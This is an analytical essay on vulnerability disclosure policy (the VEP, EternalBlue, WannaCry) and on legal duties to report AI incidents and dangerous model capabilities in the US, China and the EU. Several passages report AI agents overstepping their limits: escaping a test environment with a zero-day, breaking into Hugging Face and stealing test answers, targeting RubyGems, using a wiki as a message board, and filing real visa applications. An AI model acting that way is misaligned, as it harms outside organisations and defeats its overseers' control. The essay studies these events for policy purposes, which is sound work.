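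An annex lists four kinds of considerations that the board should weigh. The defensive ones are how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, how much damage that would do, how likely others are to find it, and whether the vendor would produce a patch that users install. Members weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, including whether the agency has another way to get the same result. They also consider how companies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw, and how the decision might affect relations with allies. The annex assigns no weights to these considerations, so two boards could reach opposite decisions about the same flaw and both comply with the charter.

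The board also has options between disclosure and silence. It can let an agency keep a flaw but limit its use, warn allied governments through classified channels, advise certain organisations on protecting themselves without explaining why, or inform the vendor indirectly. If the board decides to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally contacts the vendor, because that agency knows the flaw best, and then checks whether the vendor acts. If the vendor does nothing or moves too slowly for the risk, the government can take other steps to protect users.

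Some flaws never go through this procedure. Agencies can skip it for flaws that they find during security research or incident response and plan to disclose quickly. The more controversial exceptions cover sensitive operations and agreements with outside partners, such as non-disclosure agreements. An agency with a flaw in one of these categories records it internally and reports it directly to the board's chair. The other members learn how many flaws each agency has exempted. The detailed rules are in a classified annex.

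The FBI had already shown how a contract can keep a flaw out of the process. In early 2016 it paid an outside contractor to get into an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. That April an FBI official said the bureau had not bought the rights to the technical details, so it could not submit the flaw for review. The FBI therefore got into the phone without facing the question of disclosure, and Apple did not get the information it needed to fix the flaw.

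### EternalBlue

The best-documented case of the NSA keeping a flaw secret for too long involves EternalBlue, the agency's name for a program that exploited a weakness in how Windows shares files over a network. EternalBlue could take over a vulnerable machine without the user doing anything, so malicious software that included it could spread by itself. The Washington Post reported in May 2017, from interviews with former officials, that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. One of the former officials called the intelligence it produced "unreal". The Post also reported that officials kept the flaw secret after discussing whether it was too dangerous to do so.

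In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers, whose identity is still publicly unknown, began to release stolen NSA hacking tools, starting with some that attacked firewalls. In January 2017 they advertised Windows tools for sale. By then the NSA knew what they probably had, and it warned Microsoft on a date it has never published. Microsoft cancelled its regular patches for February and fixed the flaw on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the tool that exploited it.

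WannaCry appeared four weeks later, on 12 May. The worm used EternalBlue to spread between machines, encrypted the files it found and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. Within days, Europol counted more than 200,000 infected computers in about 150 countries. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most new infections by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

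Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry had infected or disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service, along with nearly 600 family doctors' practices. It estimated that patients lost more than 19,000 appointments. In 2018 the health department put the cost at £92 million, about £20 million of it during the attack and the rest from restoring systems afterwards. Flashpoint (2017) grouped WannaCry with NotPetya, a more destructive attack that used the same Windows flaw in June 2017. A former White House official later estimated NotPetya's worldwide damage at around $10 billion.

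As the NSA's defenders point out, Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, and many victims had not installed it, as with Code Red in 2001. But users had only those 59 days to install it, although the NSA had known about the flaw for more than five years. If the agency had told Microsoft in 2012, some machines would still have lacked the patch in 2017, but surely far fewer, and there would have been no finished NSA exploit to steal. The late warning was still valuable, because without it the Shadow Brokers would have published EternalBlue before any patch existed.

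Outsiders may also have had some of the NSA's techniques before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which others have linked to China, was using a version of an NSA tool in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. The group had combined the tool with its own Windows exploit, which used one of the other flaws that Microsoft fixed in March 2017. Symantec thought the group might have captured the tool by observing an NSA attack. Every use of a secret flaw gives the victim a chance to record it, so others have more chances to copy the flaws that the agency values enough to use often.

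### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

NSA officials call a weakness that only the United States can exploit "nobody but us". Keeping such a flaw secret does the public little harm unless someone steals it, but keeping quiet about a flaw that others are likely to find soon leaves the public exposed to attack. Daniel's 2014 questions and the 2017 charter both require officials to estimate how likely others are to find a flaw, and in 2017 two research teams tried to measure that likelihood.

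For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, studied rare records of more than 200 exploits. A private group had built the exploits between 2002 and 2016 and shared the records with them. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public, through a patch, an advisory or some other announcement. On average, a flaw stayed undisclosed for 6.9 years after the group discovered it, although a quarter became public within about a year and a half and another quarter stayed undisclosed for more than nine and a half years. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of a typical collection of such flaws in a year. They found no characteristic that reliably indicated whether a flaw would stay undisclosed for long.

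In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher number. They collected more than 4,300 flaws, mostly serious ones, from the public records of the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Google's Android system and OpenSSL. A vendor's bug tracker usually notes when a report duplicates an earlier one, and they used these notes to count flaws that at least two parties had found independently. Between 15% and 20% were rediscovered within a year. In Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days and about 20% within 90 days.

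The two studies covered different kinds of bug hunting. RAND's exploit developers deliberately looked for flaws that others would miss and that would stay useful for years. The records in *Taking Stock* come from popular products where many researchers, some of them paid for each bug, were searching the same code at the same time. The studies also measured rediscovery differently. Ablon and Bogart could count only flaws that eventually became public, so their rate misses cases where a foreign intelligence service found a flaw and quietly used it. Herr, Schneier and Morris relied on duplicate reports to the vendor, which mostly stop when the vendor releases a patch. RAND's sample is probably the closer match for the flaws that an agency like the NSA would choose to keep, but its rate is better read as a minimum.

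Small annual rates also add up over the years that an agency might hold a flaw. If the chance of rediscovery stayed at 5.7% a year, then about 25% of flaws would be rediscovered within five years, because 1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 0.25. At 20% a year the figure is 67%. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw for one more year should do so only if

*V* > (*r* + *s*) × *H*

where *V* is the value of the intelligence from that year, *r* is the chance that someone hostile finds the flaw, *s* is the chance that someone steals or captures the agency's tool, and *H* is the harm that would follow. (The formula treats *r* and *s* as small enough to add.) Suppose an attack would cost $1 billion and the chance of theft is 1%. With *r* at 5.7%, the intelligence has to be worth more than $67 million a year. With *r* at 20% it has to be worth more than $210 million. Like a vendor choosing when to release a patch,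 the agency bears only part of the harm. It collects *V*, while hospitals and companies bear most of *H*. The VEP is supposed to correct for this by giving other departments a vote.

### What the government discloses, and what its critics want

The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it had internally reviewed in products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had used those flaws before disclosing them. The remaining 9% included flaws that vendors had fixed before the NSA could tell them.

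Congress later required the Director of National Intelligence to report every year on the VEP, with an unclassified appendix on disclosures. The first public figures were for fiscal year 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 flaws disclosed to vendors or the public. Agencies had submitted 29 of these for the first time. The other ten were flaws from earlier years that officials had reconsidered, so the yearly review does sometimes lead to the disclosure of a flaw the government had kept secret. The appendix gives the number known to have been patched as "unknown", although the charter calls for the agency that contacts a vendor to follow up.

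Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* noted that the government did not reveal how many flaws it discovered that year and kept, so the 39 it disclosed could be nearly all of what agencies found or a small part. Healey estimated in 2016 that the NSA's stock was in the dozens, far smaller than the thousands that some people imagined, but he was working from public statements and leaks. Zero Day expects the number kept to rise because the second Trump administration has promised more government hacking.

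In a 2016 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, pressed for more openness. They argued that publishing aggregate numbers, such as how many flaws agencies find, how many they disclose and how long they hold the rest, would not reveal how anyone had found the flaws. They wanted the president to put the process into an executive order, so that it would not depend on the interest of whoever held Daniel's job. They also wanted to move the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security, which defends civilian networks, and to stop agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements that block a review. The charter published the criteria and introduced annual reports, but it left the secretariat at the NSA and kept the exception for non-disclosure agreements. It is only policy, so a president can change or ignore it. The PATCH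 Act, a 2017 bill to put the process into law, never passed. Six months after the charter appeared, the White House abolished the cybersecurity coordinator's post.

New America's Open Technology Institute had long campaigned to reform what it called a highly secretive process, and it welcomed the charter in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). Schneier was less satisfied. He argued that Americans run the same software as the NSA's targets, so a flaw kept for use against foreigners also endangers hospitals and banks at home. He thought that any process that let something as dangerous as EternalBlue go unpatched for years was not serving national security well, and that the charter's exceptions were broad enough to cover almost anything. It is not publicly known whether EternalBlue ever went through the VEP, which existed throughout the five years but was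 little used in the early part of that period.

Dave Aitel, a former NSA employee, and Matt Tait, formerly of its British counterpart GCHQ, criticized the process from the other side. They argued in a 2016 article for Lawfare, a national security publication, that the VEP damages intelligence work and makes the public little safer. A flaw that has supported several operations is hard to replace. Once the vendor publishes a patch, a foreign government can search its old network records for signs that the flaw was used, discover past American operations, and perhaps link them. Russian or Chinese hackers probably rely on different flaws, so the patch does not hinder them.

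Joyce defended the government's practice of keeping some flaws secret, but he also called weighing the risks a vital government responsibility. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that agencies need some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until 2017, compared disclosing every flaw to unilateral disarmament, since rival states would not disclose theirs.

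Aitel and Tait are right that disclosure can expose old operations, and outsiders cannot judge how much intelligence the process has lost. Their claim that disclosure adds little security depends on how many flaws there are. As Schneier argued in 2014, building on a question from the security expert Dan Geer, if serious flaws are rare, each one the NSA gets fixed noticeably reduces the number left for attackers. If they are plentiful, fixing one helps only when attackers would have found that same flaw. At RAND's rate, such rediscovery is rare enough that keeping a few well-guarded flaws for a limited time can be reasonable. Keeping a flaw that could power a worm is much harder to justify, because *H* is then so large that even a small chance of theft or rediscovery outweighs years of good intelligence.

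### The VEP since AI began finding flaws

Both rediscovery studies cover a period when people did nearly all the searching for flaws. AI models have since made rediscovery more common, as the duplicate reports to Linux maintainers suggest. This weakens Aitel and Tait's argument, even though the models have also shown that serious flaws are plentiful. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found it before the public patch. If a rumour can be enough to find a flaw, keeping one secret becomes riskier each time an agency uses it or briefs another department. RAND's 5.7% rediscovery estimate is probably far too low for any flaw that a current model can find, though nobody has published a new one.

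The procedure also has a problem of scale. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP in one year, while Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 to open-source projects by early November 2026. A board that meets monthly cannot examine flaws individually at that rate, and an annual review is very slow if others may find the same flaw within weeks. Healey and Daniel wrote in September 2026 that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive use because AI will soon find so many more. Melissa Hathaway, another former White House cybersecurity official, described growing tension between offensive and defensive interests in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). She wants governments to focus on coordinated repair.

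The Trump administration has so far created a clearinghouse for software flaws alongside the VEP, without publicly changing the VEP itself. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse to find and check flaws and coordinate patches, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyberdefense agency. In July the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, had begun to take in flaws from industry. Neither the order nor the announcement mentions the VEP.

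The gap matters because the NSA advises the clearinghouse, which collects unpatched flaws from others. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objected in June that the order does not require public disclosure, so the NSA and other agencies would control the flaws. That goes further than the order's text, which makes repair the clearinghouse's purpose. If officials intend to pass a flaw on quickly, the charter lets them skip the review. But the order does not forbid an intelligence agency from using what it learns from the clearinghouse while a vendor works on a patch, and it sets no deadline for telling the vendor. Companies deciding whether to send their findings would have good reason to ask for both a ban on such use and a deadline.

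The same order lets developers give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. If NSA staff used such a model to find a software flaw, the flaw would fall within the scope of the VEP because it would be newly discovered and not public. However, the order provides for confidentiality and limits on use, to protect the developer's property. Depending on how officials and companies write those terms, such a flaw could fall under the charter's exception for agreements with partners, as the FBI's iPhone flaw in effect did.

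### Dangerous capabilities and the offensive stake

The charter was written for weaknesses in products, and it fits other AI findings poorly. A jailbreak might count as a weakness in a commercial system, but the charter excludes mere misuse of a device's available features, and a lawyer could argue that a jailbreak is exactly that. A model's ability to break into networks is not a flaw in the model. So the VEP would not require an agency that learned of such an ability first to consult anyone about whether to warn the power companies and hospitals that the model could be used against.

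The agency might also prefer to keep the findings secret. A model that can break into hardened networks is useful for the agency's own hacking, and more useful while the targets do not know what it can do. Techniques for hijacking AI assistants with hidden instructions would also be worth keeping secret if foreign officials rely on such assistants. The temptation to withhold the cryptographic weaknesses that AI developers reported to the US government in 2026 could last for years, because users need that long to change their encryption.

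Still, a government that hears first about a model's capability has less control than the NSA had over EternalBlue. Microsoft didn't know about the flaw EternalBlue exploited until the NSA told it. The developer of an AI model usually knows what testers found, can restrict the model without permission, and can warn outside defenders unless it has signed away that right. Official silence is most dangerous when an agency's own staff make the finding, or when an outside finder tells only the agency.

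The choice of agency also makes some difference. CISA has no spying mission, though under the charter its department is only one of ten members of the board. Britain publishes a similar process in which the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a defensive body, oversees the decisions, but the centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. A finder who suspects that the agency would want to keep a flaw secret can avoid most of the problem by reporting it to the vendor on the same day, with a date for publication. The agency may still use the flaw until it is patched, but it can no longer decide whether the vendor gets the chance to patch it.

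## Who must be told by law, and how soon?

The VEP applies to flaws that US agencies already know about, and it does not require companies to tell the government anything. China and the European Union require companies to report some software flaws to the authorities, often before a patch exists. Newer laws on AI also require reports, but mostly after harm has occurred, so they may not require anyone to report a dangerous capability that a tester finds before it causes harm.

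### China's two-day rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there, including most software, to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must identify the affected versions and describe the flaw's technical characteristics. Few companies can write a patch in two days, so the ministry usually learns how a flaw works while users are still exposed to it.

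Independent researchers do not have the same duty, though the rules encourage them to tell the supplier. They generally may not publish details before a patch is available. They may not release tools for exploiting the flaw, or share an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's supplier. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore warn Microsoft about an undisclosed flaw in Windows, but not CERT/CC or a foreign hospital that runs Windows.

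In late 2021 the ministry penalised a company that had told the maintainer first. On 24 November, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported a flaw in Log4j to its maintainer, the Apache Software Foundation. Log4j is a free library that very many Java programs use to keep logs, and an attacker could take over a server just by getting it to log a short line of text. Chen had followed the customs of coordinated disclosure. But the ministry heard about the flaw only on 9 December, from other sources, as exploit code was spreading online. Two weeks later, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The suspension probably did the company little harm, but it gave other Chinese firms a good reason to tell the ministry as soon as they told the maintainer.

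*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national response team, CNCERT/CC. That team's partners include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency behind many hacking campaigns. They also include a university and a security company that have worked with military hackers. In 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days, and thought the new rules were a likely reason.

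This evidence shows that Chinese intelligence officers can probably see the reports, but it does not link any particular report to an attack. The hackers may have found their zero-days themselves. Still, China has published no equivalent of the VEP, so a company that obeys the rule cannot be sure that anyone in the government will argue for a quick repair.

### Europe's 24-hour warning

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for products that contain software. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer files all three on one online platform, which delivers them to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally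 alerts its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale.

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the text, more than 50 security experts published an open letter against this duty. They included Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services might use and foreign hackers might steal. They also feared that the duty would disrupt work between researchers and vendors. If the EU kept the duty, they wanted it to ban agencies from using the reports for spying. They also wanted the deadline to be 72 hours after a patch came out, instead of 24 hours after the manufacturer learned that attackers were using the flaw.

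In its original proposal, the European Commission justified the duty by arguing that response teams need this information to protect essential services. It also argued that an exploited flaw in one product threatens the whole market, because most products are sold throughout the EU. The final Act kept the 24-hour deadline and did not add the ban on spying. However, its preamble exempts flaws that come to light only through good-faith research, and a national team can delay passing on a sensitive report.

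The European duty is much narrower than the Chinese one because it starts only when attackers are already using the flaw. At that point, the probability in the previous section's formula that someone hostile finds the flaw is 1. An early report can still do damage, because many other attackers may not know about the flaw yet. But the users at risk also gain much more from a warning. Manufacturers have had to file these reports only since 11 September 2026, too recently to show whether the platform leaks or speeds up repairs.

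Either law can apply to a software flaw that an AI model finds. The Chinese rules require the supplier to report the flaw however it was found. Under Article 14, the duty to report a flaw depends on reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it, a test that is hard to apply to AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had used a zero-day to escape from a test environment and had then broken into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models. Nobody had told them to do this. If this happened now, the manufacturer of the exploited product could argue that no malicious actor was involved, even though the product would be just as vulnerable.

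### What counts as an incident in California and New York

Until recently, few governments required reports about AI models themselves. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, that required them for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California followed that September with SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

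A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
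- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from human control.

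Under these definitions, a thief could copy a frontier model's weights and the developer would not have to report it unless someone got hurt. The list of reportable incidents also omits the emergence of a capability, though the legislature seems to have intended broader reporting. In its findings at the start of the same law, it wrote that reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

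Even when an incident must be reported, the state may learn little about it. The report need only include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It is exempt from California's public records law. The state can forward it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. Starting in January 2027, the public will get a yearly summary without company names. These limits reduce the risk of a leak, but an official with only the required details could hardly judge how serious the incident was.

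New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators, and signed the amendments in March 2026. They bring the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the act. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting. New York's general open-records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger people.

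New York's deadline is 72 hours, but Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that it runs from when the company determines that an incident occurred. A developer that takes a month to determine this could therefore meet the deadline and still report later than California's law allows. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027.

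Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, and they apply the definition to the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth category, deception, could apply. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to steal the answers to their test, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exemption for tests probably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was small. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the most serious AI security incident then known.

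One objection is that the law requires a report only if a model deceived someone, but officials often need a report to find out whether it did. This objection seems right. The developer could investigate, but then only it would have seen the evidence it used to decide whether to report. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found at the end of November that none of the year's known breakouts had clearly met the states' definition.

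### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Officials must keep the information confidential but can share it with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

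The EU definition also depends on harm. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't have California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, so it covers much smaller events, but it still leaves out an attack that causes little damage.

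A separate Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights even if no one was hurt, which makes the Code broader than the Act on this point. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

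The Code also requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out their risk assessment and test results, before they put a model on the EU market. The report should include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office should therefore learn of a dangerous capability that testers find before release, even if there has been no incident to report. But it may learn of it only on the day of release, when officials have no time to warn outside defenders.

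Whether the law covers an unreleased model depends largely on what it means by placing a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Act's duties begin once a developer does so, and that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack chiefly to an internal research model it had never released. The Code describes incident reporting as a duty throughout a model's life, but that description leaves unclear whether the duty covers a model that customers will never use. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the computing threshold. Officials learn from this notice that a powerful model exists or is on its way, but not what testers have found in it.

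OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. On 18 September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report about another incident, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Accounts differ about a third incident, in which OpenAI agents used an abandoned German wiki as a message board. Euractiv says the company did not report it, while The Next Web, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had. OpenAI thus reported three broadly similar incidents inconsistently, probably partly because the definition is unclear.

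The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent developers its first formal requests three weeks later. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October it was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Fischer and Presta write that officials had found OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient, and that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. The investigations may therefore decide how far the duty to report extends.

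### What Washington asks for

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report a dangerous capability or a breakout. The Trump administration has instead asked companies for early access to their models. Under Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, companies can give officials up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it, if the director of the NSA decides that the model qualifies. The order told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director bases the decision on the results. Because the threshold is classified, outside evaluators cannot tell whether their findings cross it. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies while the model is still in development.

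The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. All of this is voluntary, and nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for a new model. Officials alarmed by what they saw would need some other power to stop a release, such as the export controls they applied to Fable 5.

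The order's threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

In August the administration turned the order into a framework, briefed a few large companies on it, and decided not to publish it. Public information about it comes mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition was clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to be exempt. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible and planned to hold them in secure facilities, with limits on access even for the developer's own staff.

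Asking for launch-ready models is practical because an early version may lack the safeguards and skills of the final one. But if testers find a capability in a partly trained model months earlier, people outside the company might not learn of it until shortly before launch.

Nolan also quotes critics with different politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, saw the beginnings of a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would create civilian-led oversight. Thierer's worry conflicts with the plain wording of the order, but because the framework is secret, it is hard for outsiders to check that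 companies are free to refuse.

In the autumn the administration began to demand reports as well. On 29 September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Nine days later Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but searched for the real one when the copy failed to load, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications. Philadelphia police said they had also received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model.

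The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, calling this "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. The statement also did not define an incident or specify how many hours "immediately" allows. The task force told Anthropic to be fully open with both the affected organisations and the public at once. That is appropriate for an incident such as a mistaken visa application, but it would be reckless for a working jailbreak.

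The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. One of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Including jailbreaks matters because a tester can find one before anyone misuses it. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies, including the NSA, published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, which are also voluntary.

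The main risk to a company that ignored the Force would be damaged relations with the government, and perhaps lost federal contracts, rather than a fine. That risk may be enough to make large developers report embarrassing incidents, but it is less likely to work when a company and the government disagree about whether anything reportable happened.

### A dangerous capability before anyone is hurt

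Suppose a testing company under contract to a large US developer finds that an unreleased model can break into well-defended corporate networks by itself. The model stayed inside its test environment, deceived no one and caused no harm. The developer plans to sell the model in the United States and Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The testing company reports the finding to the developer, as its contract requires.

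| Rule | Must the developer report the finding at once? | What others learn later |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: critical safety incidents | No, because none has occurred | Nothing |
| SB 53: internal use of models | No | California's Office of Emergency Services gets a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| SB 53: transparency report | No, because giving a model to an evaluator does not count as deploying it | The public gets a summary of the risk assessment when the model is released, possibly with redactions |
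| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, because it uses California's definition of an incident | The public gets a transparency report about the model |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | No, because there has been no harm | Nothing, unless the AI Office asks for documents |
| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | No | The AI Office gets the test results by the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | No, because taking part is voluntary | Officials may get access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
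| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Probably not, since it concerns undefined "incidents" | This depends on the reporting system that Michael is designing |

None of these rules requires the developer to tell an authority promptly. The incident rules do not apply, and the rules that do cover the finding depend on the calendar or on the developer's release plans. If the developer decided the model was too dangerous to sell and used it only internally, the transparency and Model Report rules might never apply. California would then receive the only routine notice, up to three months later, in a summary that few of its officials may read.

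A different capability would change the result in one row. If the evaluator had found that the model could help make a biological weapon, the executive order's cyber threshold would not apply, and the government would have to rely on another voluntary arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum treats such voluntary exchanges as separate from incident reporting. A developer may informally brief an agency on a novel capability or on early results from its own testers, on terms they agree between them.

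SB 53 can also turn a company's own promise into a legal duty. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If that framework commits the company to tell the government when a model crosses a certain threshold, failing to do so would break California law. But the company writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

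Lawmakers had some reason to start with incidents. A break-in or a death is easier to define than a worrying test result, and a duty to report every such result could overwhelm a small office. It could also discourage testing, since a company that does not look for a capability has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reports by testing less. They would also let companies send a bare notice first and the details later. A notice that gives only the kind of capability testers found, and roughly how severe it is, would be of little use to a thief but would still let officials follow up.

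The rules in the table impose duties on developers, so the testing company has no obligation to tell any authority. Its contract probably forbids it from telling one without permission. Employees who speak up have some protection, but it varies by place and employer.

California's whistleblower protection is broader than its reporting duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars a developer from stopping or punishing a covered employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Nobody needs to have been hurt, so an employee may tell the state about a capability that the company can lawfully keep to itself. But the protection covers only the developer's own employees who assess or manage these risks, not the staff of a testing company, and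 it does not cover telling a journalist or publishing the finding. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees, and some individual contractors, who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law mainly restrains a worker's own employer, so it would help a freelance tester hired directly by the developer more than a testing company's employee.

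The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors' staff who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for these reports. Workers may also go public in narrow circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. But the directive may not protect the tester in this example, because it covers reports of legal breaches, and a developer that keeps quiet about a dangerous capability before release may not have broken the law.

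## Does telling the developer first get the danger fixed?

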